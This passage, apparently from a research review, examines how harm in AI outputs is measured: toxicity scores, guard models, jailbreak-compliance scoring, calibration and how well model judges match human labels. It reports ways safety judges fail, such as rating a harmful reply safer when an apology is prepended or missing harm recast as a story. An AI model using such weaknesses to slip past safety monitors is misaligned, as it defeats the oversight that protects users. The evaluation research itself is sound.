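The best-known measure of offence is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity. Under the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models, in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

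Toxicity classifiers learn from human labels like those in Civil Comments, a public dataset of about 1.8 million comments from a platform that closed in 2017. Its raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). The first two answers count as 1 and the other two as 0, according to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023). A comment's score is the average over its raters, usually about ten people, so a comment that six of ten raters label "Toxic" or "Very Toxic" scores 0.6.

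This number shows how many people object but not how strongly. A comment that all ten raters find mildly toxic gets 1, while one that five find very toxic and five find harmless gets 0.5. The score is also imprecise. If half of all possible raters would object to a comment, the share among ten of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 0.16, so the comment could easily score 0.3 or 0.7. The dataset's creators call a comment toxic if it scores at least 0.5, as 8% do. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes this cutoff as a policy decision.

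Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe how Jigsaw trained a later version of its classifier on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. For each comment, the model outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −(y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p))

where y is the human label. The derivative with respect to p is −y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = y. For a comment with a label of 0.6, the best possible output is therefore 0.6. If the labels are simply 0 or 1, the best output for a group of comments that the model can't tell apart is their average label. In both cases the model learns to predict how often raters object.

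Jigsaw's documentation interprets the scores in this way. According to a passage quoted in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores do not support this reading, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. In such a dataset, a score of 0.8 would mean odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the odds fall to

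4 × 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.35 to 1

which is a probability of about 26%. This calculation assumes that toxic and non-toxic comments each look the same in both datasets.

Under the public definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either reason. A scene grim enough to make someone stop reading could therefore count as toxic even if nobody in it is rude.

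Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 90 words, so a 300-word story could turn vicious halfway through without affecting its score. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering each version. When researchers used a later version to rescore the text openings in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for testing language models, 49% fewer counted as toxic. A similar rescoring changed the order of the 37 models in a widely used toxicity ranking.

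Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Nobody will then be able to reproduce old results by scoring the texts again, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The most popular open replacement, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

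### Policy violations and guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to check users' requests or a chatbot's replies against a written policy. The policy's categories are usually part of the prompt, and the guard replies "safe" or "unsafe", then names the category if there is a violation. Its score comes from the numbers, called logits, that it assigns to the two words before choosing one:

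P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

If the logit for "unsafe" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 82%. Anyone can change the policy by editing the prompt, which makes guard models more flexible than Perspective. But whoever writes the prompt then decides what counts as harmful, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so two researchers can use the same guard model and measure different things.

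The probability can also depend on things unrelated to the policy. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave several guard models a blank space as input. Meta's Llama Guard gave it a 75.5% probability of being safe. When the input was the single word "unsafe", which breaks no rule, the probability fell to 18.2%.

In another test, a later version, Llama Guard 3, judged blank replies to 200 requests. The average probability it gave to "safe" was 62.9% for harmless requests and 16.4% for harmful ones. Since every reply was blank, the difference came entirely from the requests. A guard model could therefore flag the original passage about Marlow partly because the user had asked for advice on poisoning.

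### Compliance with a harmful request

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Researchers who test them usually want to know whether the model helped the attacker. Many early metrics counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, which exaggerated the danger because models often replied with nonsense. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score that also depends on the content of the reply.

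A judge model first decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no). It then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A program converts the two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

With the original ratings, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives the score as (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8, where c and s are the ratings for how convincing and how specific the response is. The value of r is 1 for a refusal, which therefore always scores 0, and 0 for any other response. The second version of the crime story might get a 4 for being convincing and a 5 for being specific, so its score would be (4 + 5 − 2) / 8, or 0.88.

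*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reprints the judge's instructions, some of which affect how it scores fiction. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains no specific information that would help with the request. The original passage gets 0 for this reason, although the chatbot never refused to write it. Disclaimers usually don't affect the score, but in creative writing they count as making the reply less convincing. The judge is also instructed to choose the higher rating when it is unsure, which raises scores.

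Turning the score into a failure rate requires a cutoff. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* counts any score above 0 as a failure and uses a cutoff of 0.5 for more severe cases. A vague reply rated 2 for being convincing and 1 for being specific scores 0.125, which is a failure under the first cutoff but not the second.

Even a perfect score is weak evidence of real danger. The judge rates whether the instructions are convincing, not whether they would work. Souly and colleagues also chose only requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that other researchers could publish the replies safely. A model with a perfect score will help with these requests, but its replies may give an attacker little that a search engine would not.

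### Probability multiplied by severity

Risk assessors often define expected harm as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. This works when the probability is real and the severity has a meaningful unit, such as days in hospital. For example, a one in 1,000 chance of a 10-day stay is an expected harm of 0.01 days.

Model judges usually rate likelihood and severity on short scales, and the product of the two ratings is hard to interpret. On scales from 1 to 5, a near-certain annoyance (5 × 1) and a very unlikely death (1 × 5) get the same score. The top likelihood rating is only five times the bottom one, whereas real probabilities can differ by a factor of a million.

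Other scales combine severity and likelihood in words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) had a reasoning model sort replies into four levels of harm. A reply is "negligible" if the worst possible harm is minor or if harm is extremely unlikely, and "high" if the worst possible harm is severe or if moderate or severe harm is very likely. These definitions overlap. A story with an extremely small chance of inspiring a murder fits both, so the grader has to choose between them.

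Some scales have misleading names. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, scores "harm plausibility" from 0 to 100. The instructions are to judge whether the harm is a believable result of an ambiguous request, but the fixed points on the scale describe only how bad the harm would be, from none at 0 to irreversible damage at 100. A far-fetched disaster could therefore get a higher plausibility score than a common nuisance. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) avoids this confusion by rating only severity, from 0 to 3, for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

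The probability and severity of harm also depend on the reader. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had three chatbots answer questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of the advice from 1 to 7, considering the likelihood and severity of harm and any safeguards in the reply. The advice averaged about 5 ("safe") when o3 knew nothing about the user, but the same advice averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when o3 also read a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a chronic illness, large debts and little support.

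The researchers did not formally compare o3's ratings with human ones, so the two-point drop shows how a profile changes the judge's rating but doesn't measure how much riskier the advice is. The direction of the change is reasonable, though, because the clockmaker story is also riskier for a reader who takes psychiatric medication than for most people. A metric based on the story alone can estimate the risk only for some kind of average reader.

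### Calibration

When a metric outputs a probability, researchers can check whether it is calibrated. If it is, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 should be harmful. Tests of guard models often use a variant based on confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the label it chooses. If a guard labels 100 texts with 90% confidence, about 90 of the labels should be correct.

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the texts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more texts:

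ECE = Σ (texts in bin / all texts) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a guard labels 60 texts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 48 (80%) right. It labels another 40 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 28 (70%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9%.

A metric can have a low ECE without being useful. A guard that labelled every comment in Civil Comments "non-toxic" with 92% confidence would have an ECE of 0, because 92% of the comments are non-toxic, but it would miss every toxic comment.

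Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging requests and 11.4% for judging replies, and they consider anything above 10% poor. Calibration also varied widely between datasets. For example, Llama Guard's ECE on requests ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%. Most of the models were overconfident, and the majority of their predictions had a confidence above 90%.

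Underconfidence probably explains most of the guard model WildGuard's ECE on requests disguised by jailbreaks, where it had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of its labels were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels, so if both figures describe the same requests, most of the ECE must come from cases where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied.

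Researchers can try to correct the scores without retraining the model by using temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen using labelled examples. If the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" differ by 3, the probability of "unsafe" is 95%. Dividing both by 2 lowers it to 82%, but the label stays the same. In the study, temperature scaling reduced Llama Guard's average ECE on replies from 22.7% to 19.4%, but raised the average for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model, from 11.4% to 14.5%. The researchers had chosen the constant on one dataset and applied it to the others.

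Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples, divides the probability a model gives each class by the probability it gives that class for a blank input. Llama Guard rates a blank input 75.5% safe and 24.5% unsafe. If it rates a text 60% safe and 40% unsafe, dividing gives 0.79 for safe and 1.63 for unsafe, so the text is reclassified as unsafe. This method improved calibration on requests for most of the guard models, but it raised WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.4% to 24.1%. The guard models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

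### Calibrated to opinions, not events

Calibration depends on what counts as positive. Suppose 70% of readers would object to each text in a collection. A score of 0.7 then correctly predicts the share of readers who object. But if a large panel votes on each text, the majority label will be "toxic" every time, so a metric calibrated to those labels should score every text close to 1.

Neither version of the score would show how often texts lead to injury. Suppose 1,000 stories all score 0.8 and raters label 800 of them harmful. The metric is perfectly calibrated to the raters whether one of those stories later gets someone hurt or 100 do, because calibration is checked only against their labels. In the terms that Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from measurement theory, a match with human ratings is evidence of convergent validity, while predicting observable outcomes would be evidence of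 predictive validity.

A score for likelihood of harm is harder to calibrate against real events than a weather forecast. Forecasters find out whether it rained, but someone who publishes a story rarely learns what its readers did, and serious harm is probably rare. If one text in a million led to an injury, a researcher would have to follow about 3 million texts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury, and would then have to show that the text caused it.

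### Rating the harm in generated scenarios

Another approach is to describe a harmful event in a short scenario and ask people or models how likely and how serious it is. Few studies have compared people's ratings with models' ratings. The ratings measure how people perceive the harm, not how often it happens.

Readers may not see a scenario as harmful even when it was written to be. *ManagerBench* (2025) used language models to write scenarios in which an AI system must choose between two options, one of them meant to harm people. Human annotators compared the options on a scale where 1 meant that the harmful option was much worse and 4 was neutral. The average was 2.12 when the harm was a small injury, but an almost neutral 3.75 when it was loneliness or isolation. The researchers therefore built their main test from scenarios that people had clearly judged to be harmful.

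The ratings in *ASSERT* (2023) combine likelihood and severity. Crowd workers ranked scenarios from least to most harmful, where "most harmful" meant the most likely to cause the most serious physical injury. One worker could rank a probable sprain above an improbable death while another did the reverse. The ranking would not show whether they disagreed about the facts or about how to weigh likelihood against severity.

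The most detailed comparison between people and a model began with *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), in which GPT-4 wrote scenarios about possible harms from AI and members of the public rated them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues used 234 of these scenarios to develop a model judge in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026). People had rated each scenario from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility and magnitude (how many people the harm would affect).

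The raters barely agreed, with an average reliability of 0.07, and each scenario had only six or seven raters. If 0.07 is the reliability of a single rating, the average of six or seven has a reliability of about 0.33, and even a perfect metric could not correlate with it above about 0.57. Barnett and colleagues therefore had 109 more people rate 18 scenarios about political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. That gave about 36 ratings per scenario, which would raise the highest possible correlation to about 0.85.

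The judge was OpenAI's o3-mini. On the 18 scenarios, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for magnitude and 0.616 for plausibility. These correlations are high given the ceiling, but the sample is so small that the true correlation for plausibility, the quality closest to likelihood, could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Plausibility also differs from probability. Added details can make a scenario more believable even though they lower its probability, because each one also has to come true. For example, naming the town and the make of the clocks would make the clockmaker's story more convincing without making it more likely to happen.

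Barnett and colleagues used o3-mini to estimate how much a policy would reduce a harm. A model rewrote each scenario as if the policy were in force, and o3-mini rated both versions. They excluded a policy from the analysis if a scenario's plausibility was rated below 3, but this happened less than 0.1% of the time, so the plausibility rating had almost no effect on the results.

Barnett and colleagues also repeated some of the ratings with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both gave consistently lower scores than o3-mini, but the differences between the original and rewritten scenarios did not change significantly. The judges may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of a scenario than for measuring how harmful either one is. They call the result *perceived* harm reduction and recommend that policymakers use it only to decide which policies to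 study further.

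## How well do harm scores match human labels?

In several 2026 studies, model judges agreed with human labels of harm almost as well as people agreed with each other. In another 2026 study, four judges did little better than chance. Both results can be correct, because agreement depends heavily on which texts researchers chose to label and how many of those texts were harmful.

### Studies that found close agreement

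In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept text, images, video and sound on 972 harmful requests, presented in 24 formats, such as a spoken question or a picture of the written words. Five language models judged each response, and their majority vote decided whether the tested model had understood the input, whether it had refused, and whether its response was harmful. To check these votes, three trained annotators labelled 500 responses, sampled in proportion across models and formats. The judges' vote matched the annotators' majority 92.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.84 among the annotators themselves.

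These figures are averages across all three questions. Agreement was lowest on the question about harm, at 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.78. The precision and F1 score for that question imply that the judges caught about 89% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged roughly 10% of the harmless ones. The final labels may be slightly more accurate, because people reviewed every case where the judges split three to two.

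The paper attributes only 5 of 39 disagreements about harm to errors by the judges, and the rest mostly to borderline cases and differences in cultural context. But 89.6% agreement on 500 responses would leave 52 disagreements, not 39, so it is unclear which cases this analysis covers.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied whether rewording a harmful request changes a model's response. They sent five models 370 requests, each in five versions, including a Chinese translation and a mixture of Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response gave useful help with the request. One annotator then labelled 185 responses without seeing Claude's labels, and the annotator's agreement with Claude had a kappa of 0.86. Agreement was higher for English responses (0.92) than for Chinese (0.82) or mixed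 ones (0.81).

The study had only one annotator, so it cannot show whether a second would have given the same labels. The researchers also included more unsafe responses than a random sample would contain, which gave them enough to check but tends to raise kappa.

In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) studied a narrower kind of harm, research misconduct such as inventing data. They wrote 270 scenarios in five versions each. Four versions are requests for help with misconduct, disguised to varying degrees, and the fifth is a legitimate request. Three annotators labelled 997 responses from 16 models, about 200 for each version. GPT-5.5's labels matched the annotators' majority label on 90.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.857, and Claude Opus 4.7's had a kappa of 0.868. The kappa among the annotators was 0.878.

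These kappas are probably too high. An agreement of 90.8% and a kappa of 0.857 imply that chance agreement was only about 36%, but it would be at least 50% if there were two labels and both raters used them in similar proportions. The figure is probably lower because responses to legitimate requests had their own pair of labels, "helpful compliance" and "false refusal". Judges and annotators always knew which pair applied, but the calculation counts choosing from the same pair as agreement beyond chance. On the 797 responses to misconduct requests alone, GPT-5.5 agreed with the annotators about 89% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.77.

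Agreement also varied between versions. It was 93.0% and 96.5% for the two misconduct versions that ask the model to produce something, such as a paragraph reporting invented results, and 87.5% and 77.7% for the other two, which more often ask for advice. A model either writes the fake paragraph or doesn't, but advice can mix legitimate suggestions with help for the misconduct. The annotators also found these cases harder, and were unanimous on only 77.2% of the responses in the worst group.

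Results for hate speech are similar. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge's labels matched human labels on 788 of 900 generated texts (87.6%). The judge labelled 58 non-hateful texts as hateful and missed 19 hateful ones.

### An audit of flagged responses

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) got much worse results on adversarial prompting, in which someone tries to get past a model's safety training. They used four open models and 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. A version of Souly and colleagues' judge, which scores compliance, rated every response from 0 to 1. People then labelled 6,642 responses that the judge had scored above 0.5.

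The labellers scored each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. A 3 meant the model gave some relevant information with significant caveats or gaps. The labels record whether the model complied, not whether its answer would work, so malicious code that doesn't run could still count as harmful.

Of the responses that the first judge had flagged, 1,437 (about 22%) were harmful by this standard. The other 5,205 (about 78%) were false alarms according to the human labels. The paper's text swaps the two percentages.

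The researchers next selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, and tested four other judges on them: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. The paper gives their average accuracy as both 53% and 57%, while guessing would give 50%. A different cutoff for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. On responses by Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of adversarial prompting.

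A judge's accuracy depends on the share of hard cases in the sample, so the study does not show that these judges are wrong about nearly half of all responses. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that any judge labels correctly. The other 1,000 are hard cases, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless half might include a crime story that seems to promise instructions for poisoning but never names a poison. A judge that guesses at random on the hard cases gets about 500 of them right, so its accuracy is about 95% if people label all the responses and about 50% if they label only the hard cases.

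The audit is close to the second situation, because the first judge had already removed most of the easy negatives. Schwinn and colleagues' filtering was sensible, since most adversarial prompts fail and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have revealed few mistakes. But the sample leaves out every harmful response that the first judge missed, so the audit cannot measure how often that judge missed harm.

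Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. If a model tries to give bomb-making instructions but writes nonsense, the human labellers count the response as harmful because the model complied, but a judge that looks for useful content could reasonably call it safe. Careless labelling is a less likely explanation, because the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

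### Judges that share mistakes

If two judges' mistakes were unrelated, the second would be as accurate on responses the first had flagged as on any others. The low accuracy in the audit therefore suggests either that the judges share mistakes or that they are all poor at judging this kind of text.

Schwinn and colleagues found direct evidence that judges tend to mislabel the same responses. They measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three judges had all labelled wrongly. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on these responses. If their mistakes were unrelated, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

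Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. To measure it, the researchers calculated a concordance score for each response:

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that label the response harmful. The concordance is 1 if all four judges agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average concordance was close to 1 but the judges' labels were consistently wrong. On those requests, checking one judge against the other three would have shown almost perfect agreement.

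Studies of other tasks show how much information a panel loses when its members make similar mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on a classification task unrelated to harm, and φ was 0.391. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent mistakes would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculated about 3.5 effective judges for a panel of ten that chose between pairs of responses.

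Even in *SciIntBench*, one of the favourable studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same label 92.4% of the time on the version of the misconduct requests with the lowest agreement, but each matched the annotators' majority only about 77% of the time on a smaller sample of those responses. The two judges may have shared an idea of misconduct that differed from the annotators', although the annotators often disagreed with each other.

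Schwinn and colleagues propose testing models only on requests that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This is probably an overestimate for new responses, since they chose the requests and measured the improvement on the same data. The selection also makes judging easier without improving the judges, and a model could be dangerous on the requests left out.

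### Apologies and wordy answers

A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge that looks only for apologies would match many human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether judges rely on apologies in this way. They used 11 models available in 2024 as judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Each judge read 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts on topics such as misinformation and self-harm, and chose the safer response in each pair or declared a tie.

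The judges agreed with trained annotators on 62% to 71% of the pairs. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions. If two responses were equally safe, the judges had to declare a tie, but the annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written one. Agreement was lowest on self-harm, where no single judge exceeded 59%, although only 108 pairs covered that topic.

The judges were mostly consistent when the researchers repeated the test. Between 0% and 5.7% of their verdicts changed, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models' replies. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still change a close verdict. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdicts most often, but these changes largely cancelled out. No judge's overall win rate for a model moved by more than 0.6 percentage points.

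To test how an apology affects the judge's verdict, the researchers added one to the start of a response and had the judge compare this version with the original. For example, they put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before a list of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. Both versions contained the same harmful content, so the correct verdict was a tie.

Nine of the 11 judges tended to rate the apologetic version as safer. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share of verdicts favouring the apology was 97 percentage points higher than the share favouring the original. Cohere's Command R had the opposite bias, favouring the original by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral.

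The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test. The researchers paired responses from two different models and added an apology to all the responses from one of them. The largest increase in that model's win rate was 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With Command R as the judge, the win rate fell by 8 points. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies determines the verdict. In an ordinary pair, one response is often clearly safer, so the apology makes less difference. Still, a 15-point change could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar safety.

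Wordiness mattered less. The researchers used Command R to lengthen responses without changing their meaning. When judges compared a response with its longer version, most of those with a clear preference chose the shorter one. In the realistic test, longer wording changed win rates by at most about 2 points. This experiment gives little reason to expect safety judges to reward length, as judges of creativity often do. Earlier studies may have found a stronger effect because their longer responses also contained more information.

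A judge could have high agreement with people and still show these biases. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement with the annotators, 71%, but favoured the apologetic version by 66 points. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement, 62%, and was hardly affected. A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases reduced the effect of apologies but did not remove it. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better, but anyone can repeat the test on a current judge without new human labels.

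### The same judges on different texts

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested two of the judges that later did badly in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. They used 100 responses from an existing dataset in which three people had labelled each response. Llama Guard 3 matched the human labels on 92% of them and HarmBench's classifier on 83%. Half of the responses were harmful, as in the audit's balanced subset, so the rarity of harm cannot explain why the same judges scored close to chance on that subset. The difference must come from the responses themselves or from how people labelled them.

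One possibility is distribution shift between the texts used to validate the judges and those in the audit. Eiras and colleagues produced a mild version of this by having a language model rewrite all 100 responses in different styles. When a person labelled the rewritten versions, the labels for the storytelling style matched the originals perfectly. Some of the judges were less steady:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, as a story |
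|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

HarmBench's classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses when they were turned into stories, up from 6. It also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, 7 instead of 11, so it had become more inclined to call responses safe. A lower cutoff for flagging might catch some of the missed responses. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, raised slightly more false alarms on the stories. Good results on ordinary chatbot replies may not carry over to fiction, so anyone who uses a judge on fiction should test it on fiction. Turning the responses into bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

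Subject matter can have a similar effect. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of the harmful responses in the original 100, but it missed 34.5% of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation. Some of those items fall outside the categories that Llama Guard 3's developers designed it to cover. The test includes statements hostile to a group that contain no slurs, such as a demand to exclude disabled children from public schools. A judge that relies on offensive words can miss these.

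Judges can also be too lenient in a specialised field. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the best of three safety grades to 61 of 88 conversations about cancer treatment. Two medically trained annotators, after settling their disagreements, gave it to only 42. The study's rates of unsafe advice are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

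The other possibility is that researchers chose unusually difficult responses to label. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) labelled 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automatic judges had disagreed. Its researchers considered only 132 clear enough to call safe or harmful. On those, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%). Both rates are well above chance but well below the roughly 90% agreement in *Omni-SafetyBench* and *SciIntBench*, which sampled across all responses.

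Both explanations probably apply to the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. They emphasise distribution shift, and accuracy did vary with the model that wrote the responses and the type of adversarial prompting. But the judges also did badly on responses to unaltered requests. On these, HarmBench's classifier was as low as 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and only 58% accurate for one of the larger models. Text distorted by adversarial prompting cannot explain those results, so the selection of hard cases probably had a large effect. To separate the two causes, researchers could label a random sample of all the responses from the same experiment, including those the first judge passed as safe.

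### When harm is rare

A judge can be accurate on both harmful and harmless texts and still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are harmful. A judge with 90% recall (sensitivity) flags 90 of the 100 harmful responses. If its specificity, the share of harmless responses it passes, is 95%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged responses are harmful, so its precision is about 15%.

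The general formula is

precision = (recall × h) / (recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h))

where h is the share of all responses that are harmful, known as the base rate. The flagged share, 5.85%, is also nearly six times the true rate of harm, so a researcher who simply reported it would make the model look much more dangerous than it is.

The base rate affects kappa as well. These are the results for the same judge at three base rates:

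| Harmful share | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 95% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 67% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 15% |

The judge is the same in every row. A study with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses would report a kappa of 0.85, close to the best results in the favourable studies. If a company used the judge on ordinary conversations, where harm is rare, most of the judge's flags would be wrong.

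This is why oversampling unsafe responses tends to raise kappa. Zhou and colleagues also compared Claude with GPT-4o on 250 responses without oversampling. The two judges agreed on 95.2% of the responses, but kappa was only 0.67. One judge flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other flagged 19, or about 8% each. The published figures imply that 14 responses were flagged by both judges, which is just over half of the 26 that at least one judge flagged. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its two judges agreed on 90.25% of 400 responses, but one of them passed 26 of the 62 that the other had flagged.

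A low base rate could also explain why only 22% of the flagged responses in the audit were harmful. The judge in the worked example would have a precision of about 22% if 1.5% of all responses were harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues say that the vast majority of adversarial prompting attempts fail. The judge that chose their sample may therefore have been fairly accurate across all responses, but nobody labelled the responses it did not flag, so its recall and false positive rate are unknown. A low base rate cannot explain the poor results on the balanced subset, where half the responses were harmful.

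Low precision does occur in practice. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, discusses a test of three classifiers on messages from real users, of which only a few percent were harmful. Their precision was 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7%. By comparison, 43.7% of the texts in one of the paper's own test sets are harmful. A classifier that flags many texts can do well on such a set and badly on real messages, so the best classifier in one setting may not be the best in the other. The three classifiers were tested on users' messages rather than generated text, but the share of harmful texts affects precision in the same way for both.

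*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, calculates what precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of texts were harmful. It takes recall and the false positive rate from the unfavourable ends of their confidence intervals. This caution matters because small tests can miss rare errors. If a judge raises no false alarms on 50 harmless texts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. With a recall of 90%, its precision could then be as low as 13% if 1% of texts were harmful, even though it was 100% in the test.

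The judge in the worked example would need a false positive rate of about 0.9%, down from 5%, for half of its flags to be correct. To be reasonably sure that the rate was that low, researchers would have to test the judge on at least 330 harmless texts and find no false positives. If they found any, they would need more texts.

False alarms distort results even more when researchers count a model as having failed on a request if the judge flags any one of its responses. Schwinn and colleagues describe this practice as standard in tests of adversarial prompting. Suppose a model gives 50 harmless responses to a request. If the judge wrongly flags each one with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real figure would probably be lower, because responses to the same request often resemble each other and the judge's mistakes would not be fully independent.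 Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses before concluding that a model has failed.

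## How can a harm metric be checked when there is no agreed answer?

Precision, recall and kappa all compare a metric with labels that someone has decided to treat as correct. The clockmaker story may not have a correct label. Nine careful people could apply the same rule against encouraging dangerous medical choices and split five to four, so that one person's vote decides whether a judge counts as right. Researchers can check a metric without a correct label in several ways, and which one they should use depends on why people disagree.

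### Why raters disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why raters disagree. First, raters may make mistakes. For example, many datasets show both a request and a chatbot's reply but allow only one label for the pair, so a rater may mark a polite refusal "unsafe" because the request was harmful. Second, the instructions may allow several answers. A ban on offensive language, for instance, may leave unclear whether a history lesson can quote it. Third, raters may understand the rule in the same way but have different values.

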